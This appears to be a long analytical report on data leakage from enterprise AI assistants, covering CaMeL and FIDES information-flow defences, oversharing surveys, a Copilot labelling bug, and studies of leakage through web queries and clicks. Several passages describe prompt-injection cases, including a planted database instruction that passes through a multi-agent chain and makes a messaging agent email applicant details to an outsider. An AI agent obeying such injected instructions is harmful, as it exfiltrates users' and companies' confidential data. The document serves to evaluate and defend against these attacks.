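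Bhatt and colleagues object that a fixed plan doesn't stop the assistant from hiding a confidential fact in an innocent-looking reply, and that such hiding can defeat CaMeL's policies too. They are right about the plan, but the second claim seems too strong for policies based on who may read the data, because those depend on what the model read rather than how its text looks. A reply based on a file that Bob can't open still can't be sent to Bob, unless Alice approves it without noticing the hidden fact.

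Unlike FIDES's planner, CaMeL's can't read the data and then revise its plan. It can only write alternative branches in advance. This makes CaMeL very secure but often unhelpful. When *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version of CaMeL's released code on AgentDojo, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. *SecureClaw* proposes a competing system, which completed 59, so it is not a neutral source for the comparison. CaMeL is also expensive to run. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that the median task took about 2.8 times as much model input and 2.7 times as much output as with no defence.

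Newer models lose less performance under CaMeL's restrictions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with five models on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks that several AI agents carry out together. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

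They also found that the guarantee fails when one CaMeL agent gives work to another. In their demonstration, a coordinating agent had a database agent fetch details of job applicants, then asked a messaging agent to send a summary to Julie on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the details to an outsider. The instruction didn't change the first two agents' plans, but it was carried into the summary, which the coordinator included in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as its user's words, so it sent the email as well.

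Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by making agents pass instructions and data separately. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL on its own, and none with the fix. None of these tests used data policies, so they measured how well CaMeL protects the plan, but not how well it enforces lists of readers.

Protecting the plan helps less when an assistant operates a computer by clicking on the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) used a CaMeL-style plan for such work and kept up to 57% of leading models' performance. An attacker could still disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the assistant would click on it because its plan included handling cookie notices. Data policies are also hard to apply here. A policy can limit who receives an email, but a click might log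 in, delete a file or open a hostile site, depending on what is on the screen.

### Objections in practice

Restrictions accumulate as the assistant reads more files. If each of five files were open to a random 80% of staff, only about a third of staff could read an answer based on all five (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33). Real permissions overlap much more, so an answer based on five files in one deal folder could usually be read by everyone with access to the folder. But after a long conversation that covers several departments, the assistant may be unable to share anything with anyone except the person asking.

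An employee can start a new conversation, and containers keep many labels out of the planner's context. Costa and colleagues also mention a method that identifies which passages mattered and has the model rewrite the answer from those alone. The new answer needs only those passages' labels, but the model has to do extra work.

Someone also has to label the data and write the policies. CaMeL has a separate policy for each tool, and Tallam and Miller (*Operationalizing CaMeL*, 2025) warn that an organisation with hundreds of tools would end up with duplicated and inconsistent policies. They recommend shared rules that administrators can manage centrally. The problem may be smaller than it sounds, since Kolluri and colleagues say the two rules from the FIDES work are enough in most practical situations. A company can also take many of its reader lists from existing access control lists, but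 it would copy any errors in them. If a restructuring plan were mistakenly open to all staff, its label would permit all staff too, so the company would still need to correct its access permissions.

Leaving a tool unlabelled can do more damage than labelling it wrongly. Microsoft added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for developers, in May 2026. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), FIDES treats an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. If a developer forgot to label an HR database, the assistant could send its contents anywhere. Microsoft has asked developers whether FIDES should treat unlabelled tools as untrusted instead.

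A policy that is checked only at the moment of action can also stop a long task at its last step. CaMeLoT, built by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks CaMeL's program before it runs and reports problems to the planner so that the planner can write a better program. Rules that depend on who can actually read a file still can't be checked until the program runs.

Exceptions need a person's approval, which can bring back consent fatigue. Kolluri and colleagues argue that labels can still reduce the number of requests, because many current agents ask before every consequential action. They built PRUDENTIA, a version of FIDES whose planner knows the rules and takes them into account. On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o4-mini model, FIDES needed about 37 approvals across all the tasks it completed and PRUDENTIA needed about 19, although PRUDENTIA completed slightly fewer tasks (73% against 76%). With o3-mini,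 PRUDENTIA completed 59% of tasks without any approval, compared with 24% for an agent that asked before every consequential action.

These figures count the approvals each run would have needed, assuming people would grant them. They don't measure how carefully people would decide. They also don't apply to web search, where Copilot sends its queries to Bing without asking each time, so label checks would add interruptions.

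PRUDENTIA can also prompt the user to approve a source once, so that an email listing ten tasks needs one approval instead of ten. But this also makes any hidden instruction in the email trusted. Kolluri and colleagues decided against a similar shortcut for releasing private data, because whether a release is appropriate depends too much on the situation.

The most obvious objection is that few products use information-flow control. FIDES is still marked experimental in Agent Framework. Its standard labels have three levels of confidentiality (public, private and user identity), so they can't distinguish Fay, who may read the salary review, from Eli, who may not. Microsoft has also built prototypes that use full lists of readers, and GitHub's command-line coding assistant has experimental support for labels on some tools. These are all for software developers, and administrators can't switch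 any of them on in Microsoft 365 Copilot.

Other suppliers would have to attach labels too. When a tool that doesn't support labels returns data, the system can mark everything from the open web as untrusted and everything behind a login as private. This is safe, but it makes restrictions accumulate even faster. Microsoft says it will work with the Model Context Protocol's community on a common label format.

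## Is what employees can already open a safe limit?

If every employee can open the restructuring plan, Copilot follows the company's permissions when it quotes the plan to Brenda. People disagree about whether anything has gone wrong in this case.

One view is that an assistant exposes nothing new when it shows employees files they could already open. Petri's *Copilot Didn't Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* states this view in its title. Suppose HR leaves a site open to all staff, and Copilot shows an employee a plan stored there. HR made the mistake, and the employee could have read the plan the day before the company bought Copilot. On this view, permissions are still the right limit, because an assistant that tried to guess which permissions HR intended would sometimes refuse people files they need.

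The other answer, which Bargury gave to John, is that the effort of searching used to protect files, and the assistant has removed that effort. Security Magazine makes the same argument about files that people rarely revisit: "Before copilots, dark data stayed dark." *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports a similar view from Toni Frankola, whose company Syskit sells software for governing Microsoft 365.

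The effort of finding files never did much to stop a determined employee. Someone planning to take files to a competitor would have spent hours searching for them, and anyone could type "restructuring" into SharePoint's own search box. The assistant makes more difference for employees who aren't looking for sensitive files.

Turning on the assistant increases the risk from wrongly shared files, although defenders of the permissions are right about the cause and about who has to fix it. The damage such a file is likely to do depends on how many people can open it and how likely they are to come across it. An assistant doesn't change the number of people who can open the file, but it makes them more likely to find it. Most of the available evidence doesn't address whether that increase is slight or a hundredfold.

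### Scans of company file stores

Several security companies scan their customers' files and count the sensitive ones that large groups can open. Varonis' *State of Data Security Report* (2025) covers 1,000 organisations and nearly 10 billion files and other items. In 90% of the organisations, Varonis found sensitive files that every employee could reach through Copilot. The average organisation had more than 25,000 sensitive folders open to all staff.

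The figures come from risk assessments by Varonis, according to its *AI is a Ticking Time Bomb for Your Data* (2025). A company that agrees to such an assessment may already suspect a problem, and Varonis sells the remedy. The report does not define "sensitive". A few very large organisations could also pull the average far above what an ordinary company has.

A year later, Cyera's *Announcing the Copilot Risk Report* (2026) reported that a typical company has more than 23,000 sensitive files open to every employee. This doesn't confirm Varonis's figure, because Varonis counted folders and Cyera counted files, and one folder can hold hundreds of files. Cyera bases its figures on "hundreds" of customers' systems and doesn't explain how it chose or measured them. It also found that 97% of sensitive data had no sensitivity label. If that is roughly right, DLP rules that rely on labels would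 miss almost all the data they are meant to catch.

Concentric AI's *Data Risk Report* (2025), based on scans of customers' files from January to June 2025, found that on average 57% of the records customers shared with their whole organisation contained sensitive information. This figure is easily misread as the percentage of sensitive records that customers shared. If a company holds 500,000 sensitive records and shares 10,000 records with everyone, 5,700 of them sensitive, Concentric's figure is 57%, but the company has shared only about 1% of its sensitive records. Concentric itself confuses the two percentages in a sentence about government, retail and manufacturing customers. An older scan, in Concentric AI's *Too Much Access*, measured the more useful percentage and found that companies had overshared 16% of their business-critical data.

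Concentric's method also raises its averages. Concentric removed outliers and then left out every value below 1,000 because it assumed those customers had already fixed the problem. If three companies had 0, 500 and 4,000 exposed records, the true average would be 1,500, but Concentric would report 4,000.

In a widely repeated finding from the same scans, Concentric observed Copilot "accessing" almost three million sensitive records per organisation in half a year. This happened during a little over 3,000 interactions with users, or roughly 1,000 records per interaction. An assistant normally gives its model only a handful of passages for each answer, so employees can't have seen most of these records. Concentric doesn't define "accessing", but it may have counted everything that Copilot's search touched. Security Magazine nevertheless wrote that tools such as Copilot had "exposed" around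 three million sensitive records per organisation.

Software can detect that a spreadsheet contains home addresses and that all staff can open it, but not whether the company intended that. Companies may have good reasons for wide access, as Schafer points out, so the scans count some files as overshared when they aren't. They also miss overshared files that aren't open to everyone, such as a salary file that the wrong 50 people can open.

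I would not put much weight on any single number here, and neither should a buyer.

 The direction is more believable, because three companies scanned different customers and all found sensitive files open to entire workforces.

### What administrators report

Surveys can include companies that never bought a scan, but they measure what administrators believe. In CoreView's *Two-thirds of enterprises delay Microsoft Copilot* (2026), 66% of respondents had delayed or cancelled a Copilot deployment over concerns that AI could expose confidential SharePoint data. CoreView surveyed 279 IT, security and infrastructure decision-makers, 86% of them in the United States and 28% in technology or software. CoreView sells a product for finding and fixing SharePoint permissions and promotes it in the press release.

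CoreView's release doesn't give the wording of the survey question, so "delayed or cancelled" could cover both a company that waited two weeks and one that gave up altogether. CoreView says that 73% of organisations are concerned that AI is already surfacing sensitive information internally, but *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) gives 73% as the share of delaying organisations that named this concern as their reason. Either way, the survey measures companies' concerns and their responses, not whether Copilot showed anyone a file they shouldn't have seen.

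Syskit's survey, published in its *State of M365 governance report 2026* (2026), is better documented. Between May and July 2026, the polling firm Censuswide questioned 327 IT and security decision-makers at US and UK organisations with at least 500 employees. Of these, 76% had deployed or piloted an AI tool on their Microsoft 365 data. The survey also found that 43% had thoroughly reviewed permissions first, a figure Schafer cites. It is unclear whether this means 43% of all respondents (about 141 people) or of those with an AI tool (about 107). Like CoreView, Syskit sells tools to address the problem it surveyed.

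The two surveys could both be right, even though one found that most companies had put off the assistant and the other that most had deployed one. A company can delay a rollout in January and start a pilot in June, and Syskit counted pilots and tools other than Copilot.

Syskit also reports that 91% of respondents were confident that AI would show users only content they were authorised to see, while 58% admitted that confidential content was open to departments that should not see it. Both results can be true, although Syskit presents them as a contradiction. If the sales department can open the salary file, an assistant can show it to a salesperson without exceeding that person's permissions, but the file is still open to people who should not see it.

 

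Syskit also reports that 90% of organisations had a confirmed (39%) or suspected (51%) security incident or exposure in the past two years "attributable to M365 misconfigurations or over-permissioned access". Syskit's question doesn't mention AI and would also cover an outsider who got in through a badly configured account, so the figures don't show how often an assistant was involved.

ShareGate's *The State of Microsoft 365 2026* (2026) is the survey that comes closest to the dispute. Asked whether AI had already surfaced data it shouldn't have had access to, 29% of 851 IT leaders reported an incident, 63% reported none and 8% were unsure. The polling firm Centiment ran the survey in March 2026 in the US, Canada and five European countries (ShareGate, *Nearly 1 in 3 Organizations Report AI-Driven Data Exposure Incidents*, 2026). The exposed material included customer records (Lagonsin,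 *ShareGate survey says AI exposed data at 29% of firms*, 2026).

The 29% could be too high or too low. A company counts once whether its assistant surfaced one outdated price list or every employee's salary. But an IT leader learns of an incident only if someone notices and reports it, and an employee who sees a colleague's salary may choose not to report it. ShareGate found more incidents than average among the teams most confident in their governance. It attributes this to misplaced confidence, but teams that monitor their systems closely might be more confident and also more likely to notice incidents. ShareGate sells Microsoft 365 migration and governance software, so it too gains from alarming results.

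### Government pilots

Governments ran some of the largest early trials, and they had no permission software to sell. The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Whole-of-government adoption of generative AI* describes a trial of Copilot in the first half of 2024. Some participants reached documents they should not have had permission to open. Others saw Copilot bring up sensitive data that staff had labelled or stored badly. The evidence comes from interviews and participants' reports, and the agency does not say how many cases there were.

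One agency's representative said that staff had found information they shouldn't have had access to, but called this "a governance and data management issue - not a Copilot issue". Both sides of the dispute can cite this remark. The representative blames the permissions, as do people who defend letting an assistant inherit them, but also confirms that employees found the material once they had Copilot.

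Britain's larger trial gave Copilot to 20,000 government employees in the last three months of 2024. The Government Digital Service warns in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) that Copilot may highlight cases where users can open files they shouldn't. But its survey, which drew 7,115 responses, covered usage, effectiveness and time saved, not access to such files. Most of the organisations also kept Copilot off the internet, so the trial can't show what happens when an assistant searches both company files and the web.

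Both trials are now two years old and Copilot has changed a great deal, but they are still useful as independent confirmation that the problem occurs. The British trial was also a missed opportunity, since the organisers already had thousands of users and a survey, and could have added one question.

### The February 2026 labelling failure

In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarised emails labelled "Confidential", even though companies had set a DLP rule that should have stopped it from processing anything with that label. Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up messages in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Other folders did not appear to be affected.

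Two separate checks apply to such an email:

| Check | What it decides | Correct result | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox permission | Whether this user may open the email | Yes | Yes |
| DLP rule on the label | Whether Copilot may process its text | No | Copilot processed it |

The permission check worked, since users had written these emails themselves and were entitled to read them. The DLP rule is deliberately stricter, because a company may not want confidential text copied into an unlabelled summary or used to inform a web query, even when the person asking wrote it. Copilot did not apply that rule, and this failure of labelling controls would have happened even in a company with perfect permissions.

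After the repair, Office 365 for IT Pros tested the rule with a confidential email about an invented "Project Bunny". Copilot said it had found an internal reference but could not disclose its content. The reviewer noted that confidential messages routinely end up in Sent Items, so Microsoft could easily have tested that folder before release.

According to The Stack's *28 days later Copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore*, Microsoft issued an alert on 3 February and began deploying a fix within three hours of logging the problem. A week later, Microsoft dated the problem to 21 January but did not make clear whether that was when the error began or when customers first reported it. On 19 February, the fix had still not reached some customers.

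Microsoft told The Stack that nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* calls this true but irrelevant, because the rule governed what Copilot could process, not what the user could read. Microsoft also said its data protection policies had "remained intact". Customers' settings may not have changed, but the rule gave no protection in the two folders where Copilot ignored it.

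There is no public evidence that the error harmed anyone. A support site for England's National Health Service suggested that the service was affected, but the NHS told the BBC that the emails stayed with their creators and that no patient information was exposed, according to GMX. TechInformed (2026) reported that the public incident records don't include the number of organisations or emails involved. Microsoft did not answer when The Stack asked whether sensitive information had leaked further.

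The incident is weak evidence that assistants show employees too much, since each user saw only their own messages. It matters more to companies that haven't corrected their permissions and rely on labels instead. If a similar error affected files on the open HR site, Brenda could get a summary of the restructuring plan despite its label. Restricting the site to HR would prevent this even if the label failed.

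### The missing measurement

Varonis offers a calculation of how often an assistant might expose sensitive data. It imagines an insurance company with 2,000 employees who each enter 20 prompts a day, five days a week. That makes 200,000 prompts, which Varonis describes as 200,000 chances for exposure every week. But most prompts have nothing to do with a salary file or a restructuring plan. What matters is *f*, the fraction of prompts that bring up something the file's owner would have withheld from the person asking:

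wrong disclosures per week = 200,000 × *f*.

If *f* is one in 10,000, the company has 20 wrong disclosures a week and should probably stop and correct its permissions. If *f* is one in a million, it has about one every five weeks and could reasonably carry on, fixing permissions as it goes. None of these scans, surveys or trials measured *f*.

A company could estimate its rate of wrong disclosures from its own audit records. It would take a random sample of answers, identify the files behind each one, and ask the files' owners whether the person asking should have had access. The sample would have to be large, because even if the company checked 1,000 answers and found no wrong disclosures, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%, or 600 a week at Varonis's imaginary insurer. Checking more of the answers that draw on sensitive, widely shared files would find problems faster,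 but the company would have to adjust for this when calculating the overall rate.

To test whether the effort of searching really protected files, the company would also need to compare employees who have the assistant with those who have only ordinary search. Many companies introduce the assistant to one group of employees at a time, and during that period they could count how often people in each group reach files they shouldn't see. If the rates were similar, the case for relying on inherited permissions would be much stronger.

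A wrong disclosure doesn't necessarily cause harm. Brenda might not notice the file, or might already have heard about the layoffs from her manager. Measuring harm would require finding out what employees did with the information, such as passing on a layoff plan or resigning over a colleague's salary. So far there are reports of exposure but no count of such consequences. Many companies may already have records they could start with. In Syskit's survey, 99% of respondents had audit logging turned on for Microsoft 365, but only 27% actively reviewed the logs with alerts.

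## How much do web queries reveal about private files?

According to Microsoft, the short query that Copilot sends to Bing contains no user or company identifiers and no entire files or emails. It also doesn't include the full prompt, unless the prompt is very short, such as "local weather".

A document can still shape the query if the employee is typing in Word or another Office application with the document open, or names the document in the prompt. For example, when an employee names the internal strategy document on clean energy, Bing never receives the document, but the query "Fabrikam clean energy policy announcements" reveals its subject.

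Removing identifiers doesn't change the words of the query. Anyone who reads it learns that somebody is interested in Fabrikam's energy policy, and if Fabrikam has only three or four rivals, there are few likely senders. The text can also point directly to the company that sent it. In another of Microsoft's examples, an employee asks what a coworker decided about shipping "our Contoso product", and Copilot sends Bing the names of both the coworker and the product. The web has nothing relevant to that question, so the search was pointless.

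A reader from a large healthcare organisation raised this problem in a comment on Parekh's post about Copilot's safeguards. The reader wrote that Microsoft can truthfully say the prompt stays within its boundary, but that "the essence of the prompt is externalized".

OpenAI says ChatGPT Enterprise similarly sends Bing "disassociated" queries, without account, device or session identifiers or IP addresses, though it may add an approximate location. One question can lead to increasingly specific queries. In an example from OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, a biotech researcher asks about cancer drugs that target CCR8. ChatGPT first searches for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", reads the results, and then searches for "CHS-114 conference 2025". The extra detail came from public pages, but ChatGPT can also use information from connected apps in its queries, so later queries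 could include private details from company files. OpenAI says some connected sources restrict this.

Copilot's chat shows employees the exact web queries, but only for 24 hours. The Copilot pane in Word or PowerPoint doesn't show its queries, even though an open document can influence them.

### What an observer can piece together

In MosaicLeaks, Gurung and colleagues measured how much an outsider could learn from an AI research agent's web queries alone. Of their 1,001 chains of questions, 790 need both a fictional company's documents and public web pages. After the agent works through a chain, another language model acts as the observer. It receives the agent's web queries in order, but not the company's documents, the internal searches or the agent's answers. In real life, the observer might be the search provider, a logging system between the agent and the provider, or a browser extension.

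The chain about Lee's Market and Instagram shows how the mosaic effect works. The agent needs the company's traffic growth for 2020, which an internal document gives as 15%, before it can answer the question about Instagram. It sends three web queries:

1. It searches for Lee's Market's traffic growth in 2020.
2. It tries the same search in different words.
3. It searches for the year in which Instagram's content share was 15%.

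No single query reveals the figure. The first two are requests for a number, and the third contains a number but doesn't connect it to Lee's Market. An observer who reads all three in order can guess that the agent found its answer after the second query and that the answer was 15%, and so correctly conclude that Lee's Market's online traffic grew by that much in 2020.

The first two queries were as pointless as Copilot's search about the Contoso shipment, because the figure was in a company file. Without them, the observer would have had no reason to connect 15% with Lee's Market. An agent better at choosing where to search would have revealed less and still found the answer.

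Gurung and colleagues measure three kinds of leakage from an agent's web queries. Intent leakage is how well an observer who sees the queries can guess the questions the agent is researching. Answer leakage is how well the observer can answer questions about private facts, such as the traffic growth at Lee's Market. Full-information leakage is how well the observer can make true claims about the company without being given any questions. The answer-leakage test slightly overstates the danger, since its questions direct the observer to facts it might not have thought to look for.

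The researchers' main figure, privacy leakage, is the share of chains in which the observer gets at least one answer or claim fully or partly right. It doesn't include intent leakage.

### Results for one small model

The researchers did most of their training experiments on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model. In the table, success means the agent answered every question in a chain correctly.

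| Version of the agent | Success | Privacy leakage | Intent leakage | Full-information leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.7% | 34.0% | 51.1% | 11.7% |
| Before training, with a privacy prompt | 44.5% | 25.5% | 39.1% | 7.8% |
| After training for success alone | 59.3% | 51.8% | 63.5% | 17.1% |
| After training for success and privacy | 58.1% | 6.5% | 24.2% | 0.6% |
| Success and privacy training, minus names seen in company files | 57.5% | 2.0% | 14.0% | 0.2% |
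| Success and privacy training, minus all names | 52.6% | 1.1% | 4.7% | 0.1% |

Training the agent for success alone made the leakage much worse. The agent learned to search more, sending an average of 7.4 web queries per chain instead of 3.8, which gave the observer more queries to draw inferences from. A supplier that rewards its assistant only for correct answers could cause the same problem without noticing.

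The privacy prompt included a warning that outsiders might see the agent's web queries and an instruction not to reveal company information. It reduced leakage a little, mainly because the agent sent fewer queries, but the effect varied widely between models. With the prompt, leakage from Gemma4-31B-IT fell from 9.7% to 1.9%, while leakage from StepFun-3.5-Flash stayed at about 40%. A company that relies on such a prompt should therefore test it on the model it uses and retest it when the supplier changes the model.

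Good research doesn't seem to require leakage. Of the six untrained models in the study, Gemma4-31B-IT solved the most chains (63.6%) and leaked the least.

Privacy training changed how the agent wrote its queries. The agent still sent more queries than before training (5.1 per chain), but only 16.8% named the company, down from 42.9%, and 5.3% contained a percentage, down from 17.3%. One chain was about MediConn Solutions, a fictional healthcare company, moving to cloud computing. The agent trained only for success searched for "MediConn Solutions cloud migration 70% completion milestone", which reveals an internal figure and the company it belongs to. The privacy-trained agent searched for "healthcare technology cloud migration trends 2024-2025". Both agents answered the whole chain correctly.

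### How the privacy reward works

Gurung and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training favours the attempts that score best. Having a large model score every query for leakage would have cost too much, so they trained another copy of the small model to estimate *P*, the probability that a set of queries gives away something private. This copy learned from 26,734 examples that a larger model had judged.

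The agent sends its web queries in batches. For each batch, *w*, the training calculates two costs:

direct cost = max(0, P(w) − 0.5)

mosaic cost = max(0, P(W) − max(P(W without w), 0.5))

Here *W* is the batch plus the earlier batches for the current question and the previous question. The direct cost penalises a batch that is revealing by itself, and the mosaic cost penalises a batch that makes the earlier ones more revealing. The agent's penalty is the larger of the two costs.

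Suppose the two searches about Lee's Market have a combined *P* of 0.55, the Instagram search alone has a *P* of 0.1, and all three together have a *P* of 0.9. The Instagram search has no direct penalty because 0.1 is below 0.5. Its mosaic penalty is 0.9 − 0.55 = 0.35, so the agent loses 0.35 points for a query that would look harmless on its own.

Both kinds of penalty helped reduce leakage. It was 15.1% with only the direct penalty, 14.5% with only the penalty for extra leakage from combining batches, and 6.5% with the full method.

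The size of the rewards probably explains why the agent remained good at research. It earns 1.25 points for a round of searches that retrieves the right document and 0.25 for searching the right type of source without finding it. Since *P* is at most 1, the penalty is at most 0.5. A revealing search that finds the document therefore scores at least 0.75, which is more than a less revealing search scores if it fails. The penalty mostly matters when either query would find the document, and it then favours the one that reveals less.

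The estimates of *P* didn't have to be very accurate. In tests, the estimator missed about a quarter of the leaking sets, and more than a third of the sets it flagged were false alarms.

### Removing names from the query

A simpler defence is to remove names from each query before it is sent. Gurung and colleagues tried two versions, both using software that recognises named entities such as people and organisations. The milder filter removes the company's own name and any entity the agent has already seen in company documents. The stricter one removes every named entity.

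The milder filter may be the most useful result for companies that buy an assistant and can't train it. On the untrained model, it cut leakage from 34.0% to 11.6% and left success unchanged at about 49%. A supplier could add such a filter between its existing model and the search engine. The stricter filter is harder to justify for an agent that already has privacy training, because it lowers leakage by about one percentage point more than the milder filter but also lowers success by five points more.

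Neither filter would work for Ana's question about Fabrikam. The valuation contains Fabrikam's name, so once the assistant has read that file, even the milder filter would reduce the query "Fabrikam financials" to "financials". A filter works when a search can succeed without the name, but searches about an acquisition target usually need it.

### A second observer

In most experiments, StepFun-3.5-Flash made the observer's guesses and judged them. It had also supplied the examples for the privacy reward, so the agent might have learned to hide information from that observer in particular. The researchers therefore repeated the test on 100 chains with Anthropic's Opus 4.7 in both roles.

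| Version of the agent | Privacy leakage, StepFun | Privacy leakage, Opus | Intent leakage, StepFun | Intent leakage, Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.3% | 52.0% | 51.3% | 96.3% |
| After training for success alone | 49.7% | 75.7% | 71.0% | 99.0% |
| After training for success and privacy | 7.3% | 14.3% | 19.0% | 75.7% |

Privacy training still greatly reduced leakage of facts when Opus was the observer, but Opus could tell what the agent was researching in three-quarters of the chains. Opus judged its own guesses, so some of the increase may come from generous marking. In a separate check of the same 300 runs, the two models' scores for intent agreed only weakly.

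Privacy training would be a large improvement for a company that wants to keep its traffic growth private. It looks much less adequate for Ana's company, which wants to hide that it is researching Fabrikam at all. The stricter filter reduced intent leakage to 4.7% with StepFun as the observer, but the researchers did not report testing it with Opus.

### From the benchmark to an office

MosaicLeaks probably overstates how often an ordinary question leaks something, because the researchers wanted tasks likely to cause leaks. For each question linking one document to another, they had a model write a few trial web searches, and they discarded the question if none of those searches contained the linking detail. They also say that employees are unlikely to ask such questions directly. The 34% is therefore the share of difficult chains that leak, and the share of everyday Copilot conversations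 that leak could be far lower.

The observer also has an unusually good view, since it sees every query from one task, in order, with no other queries mixed in. The researchers call this a stress test. Bing receives ChatGPT's queries without session identifiers, so it would first have to work out which ones belong together. A company name in the text can help. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged 3.8 queries per chain and named the company in about 43% of them, or roughly 1.6 per chain. But the Instagram query doesn't mention Lee's Market. An observer who saw it among millions of other searches would probably never connect it to the first two, and so would not learn the 15%.

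Removing session identifiers should therefore protect well against the mosaic effect, but it doesn't help when a single query reveals too much. Microsoft's description of what it removes from Copilot's queries doesn't mention session identifiers, so a company worried about the mosaic effect should ask Microsoft whether it removes them.

In other respects the benchmark may understate the risk. The companies are fictional, so the observer can't combine the queries with news reports, job advertisements or what a competitor already knows. The observer also sees only one task at a time, whereas a real search provider could collect a company's queries for months.

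The absolute leakage rates don't transfer to Copilot or ChatGPT. Leakage ranged from 9.7% to 42.9% among the six untrained models, and the researchers trained only models with up to seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They tested the trained models on documents from one fictional company, which they had excluded from training. They also treated every private fact as equally sensitive, so revealing a customer satisfaction rate counted as much as revealing an unannounced partner.

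The effects of training are better supported, because the researchers found them in two other small models. In both, training for success alone raised leakage and adding the privacy reward lowered it, though not to its original level in Gemma-3-4B-IT. That model leaked in 0.7% of chains before training, 18.8% after training for success alone, and 3.7% after training for both. Before training, it hardly used the web and solved only 7% of the chains, so the low starting figure isn't evidence that it protected private information well.

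### Who might see the queries

The search provider necessarily sees the queries, but others may see them too. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) describes a browser extension that reads ChatGPT's search queries from data the ChatGPT website sends to the user's browser. OpenAI confirmed that it exposes this data intentionally, because the website uses it to display results. An extension with that much access could presumably read the rest of the conversation too, so a company concerned about this should control which extensions its employees install.

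Website owners may have seen some queries by accident. In late 2025, heise's *ChatGPT prompts apparently appeared in Google Search Console* reported on odd entries in that tool, which shows site owners which searches led to their pages. The consultant Jason Packer found about 200 that looked like whole ChatGPT prompts, some of them very personal. He thought, but wasn't completely certain, that ChatGPT had searched Google with the full prompt instead of a few keywords. OpenAI did not confirm this explanation, but said it had fixed an error that affected a small number of search queries.

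An error like this could be very damaging for Ana. If ChatGPT searched for her whole prompt and Fabrikam's website appeared in the results, Fabrikam's staff might read that her company was considering a bid. The privacy training and name filters in MosaicLeaks would help only if the software applied them to the text it actually sent.

A company that runs a research agent on its own computers to avoid outside AI providers can still reveal information through the agent's web traffic. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) examines what an internet provider could learn by seeing only which network addresses the agent visits and when, without reading any queries. Such agents visit 70 to 140 domains with recognisable timing, and the researchers' attack recovered over 73% of the "functional and domain knowledge" in users' prompts.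 This figure measures similarity in meaning, so it doesn't imply that the observer could reconstruct 73% of the words.

A hosted assistant should hide most of this pattern from the customer's internet provider if the AI supplier's servers open the pages. A company that moves its agent in-house therefore reveals less to the AI supplier but may reveal more to its internet provider.

### Agents that click

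An agent that operates a browser can also reveal information through its clicks. In *SPILLage*, Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) gave agents 180 shopping tasks on the live Amazon and eBay sites. Each prompt mixed details the agent needed with private details it didn't. In their example, a user with diabetes asks for glucose test strips and also mentions a recent divorce. An agent could search only for "glucose test strips" and still disclose the divorce by clicking a filter for divorce party supplies.

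The researchers ran each task with two agent programs and three OpenAI models, for a total of 1,080 runs. On Amazon, GPT-4o in the Browser-Use program explicitly revealed unneeded details 905 times through actions such as clicks and 182 times through typed text. On eBay, the same model and program revealed more through typed text, with 58 cases against 28 for actions, so the researchers' conclusion that actions reveal far more than text doesn't hold for every site. The balance seems to depend on the site, and perhaps on how many filters and categories it offers.

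When Roh and colleagues added a privacy instruction telling the agent not to use irrelevant information, disclosures rose from 58.9 to 86.0 per 100 actions. They suspect that the instruction drew the model's attention to the details it was supposed to ignore. The result is tentative because the test used only 13 prompts, but it is another reason to distrust privacy prompts, which had uneven results in MosaicLeaks.

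Removing the irrelevant details before the agent started worked much better. With Browser-Use, task success rose in five of six comparisons, by up to 17.9 percentage points, and fell by 3.3 points in the other. These results support giving an assistant only the files a task needs. If the restructuring plan is never in the context, the assistant can't hint at it in a search. The method doesn't solve the problem in MosaicLeaks, where the agent often needs the private fact for its next search.

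### What the logs could settle

Parekh says that Microsoft logs every web query Copilot makes, and that administrators can link each one to the prompt and response it came from. He recommends checking a sample for compliance with company policy. With a little more work, companies could use the same records to measure how much their own queries reveal, instead of estimating it from fictional grocers.

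The company could first take a random sample of conversations that led to a web search. For each query, a reviewer would mark any name, figure or topic that came from an internal file and wasn't already public. This would show how often individual queries carry private information. It would also show how many searches, like the one about the Contoso shipment, were pointless because the answer could only have been in company files.

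To test for the mosaic effect, the company could give someone outside a team a month of that team's queries, without the prompts or answers, and ask what the team is working on. It could then give another person the same queries mixed with those of several other departments. If the first person identifies the Fabrikam deal and the second doesn't, removing the identifiers that link queries gives the company real protection. If both identify it, the queries are too revealing, and the deal team needs a filter or a restriction on web search.

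If its customers agreed, Microsoft could publish how often Copilot's queries include details from company files across many organizations. Its documentation gives examples of queries but no such rates. No sample of the logs, however large, can show who read the queries at Bing, because the logs record only what Copilot sent.

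## Can outside content make the assistant leak private data?

The agent that leaked Lee's Market's traffic growth did so by searching carelessly. An outsider can also cause a leak on purpose with a prompt injection.

Outside content can make the assistant leak private data even when permissions are correct, because the assistant acts with the user's own access. Suppose an outsider sends Ana an email with hidden instructions for the assistant to pass on the Fabrikam valuation. Every permission check correctly allows access, since Ana may read both the email and the valuation. The attacker only needs to influence the assistant and have a way to get the data out.

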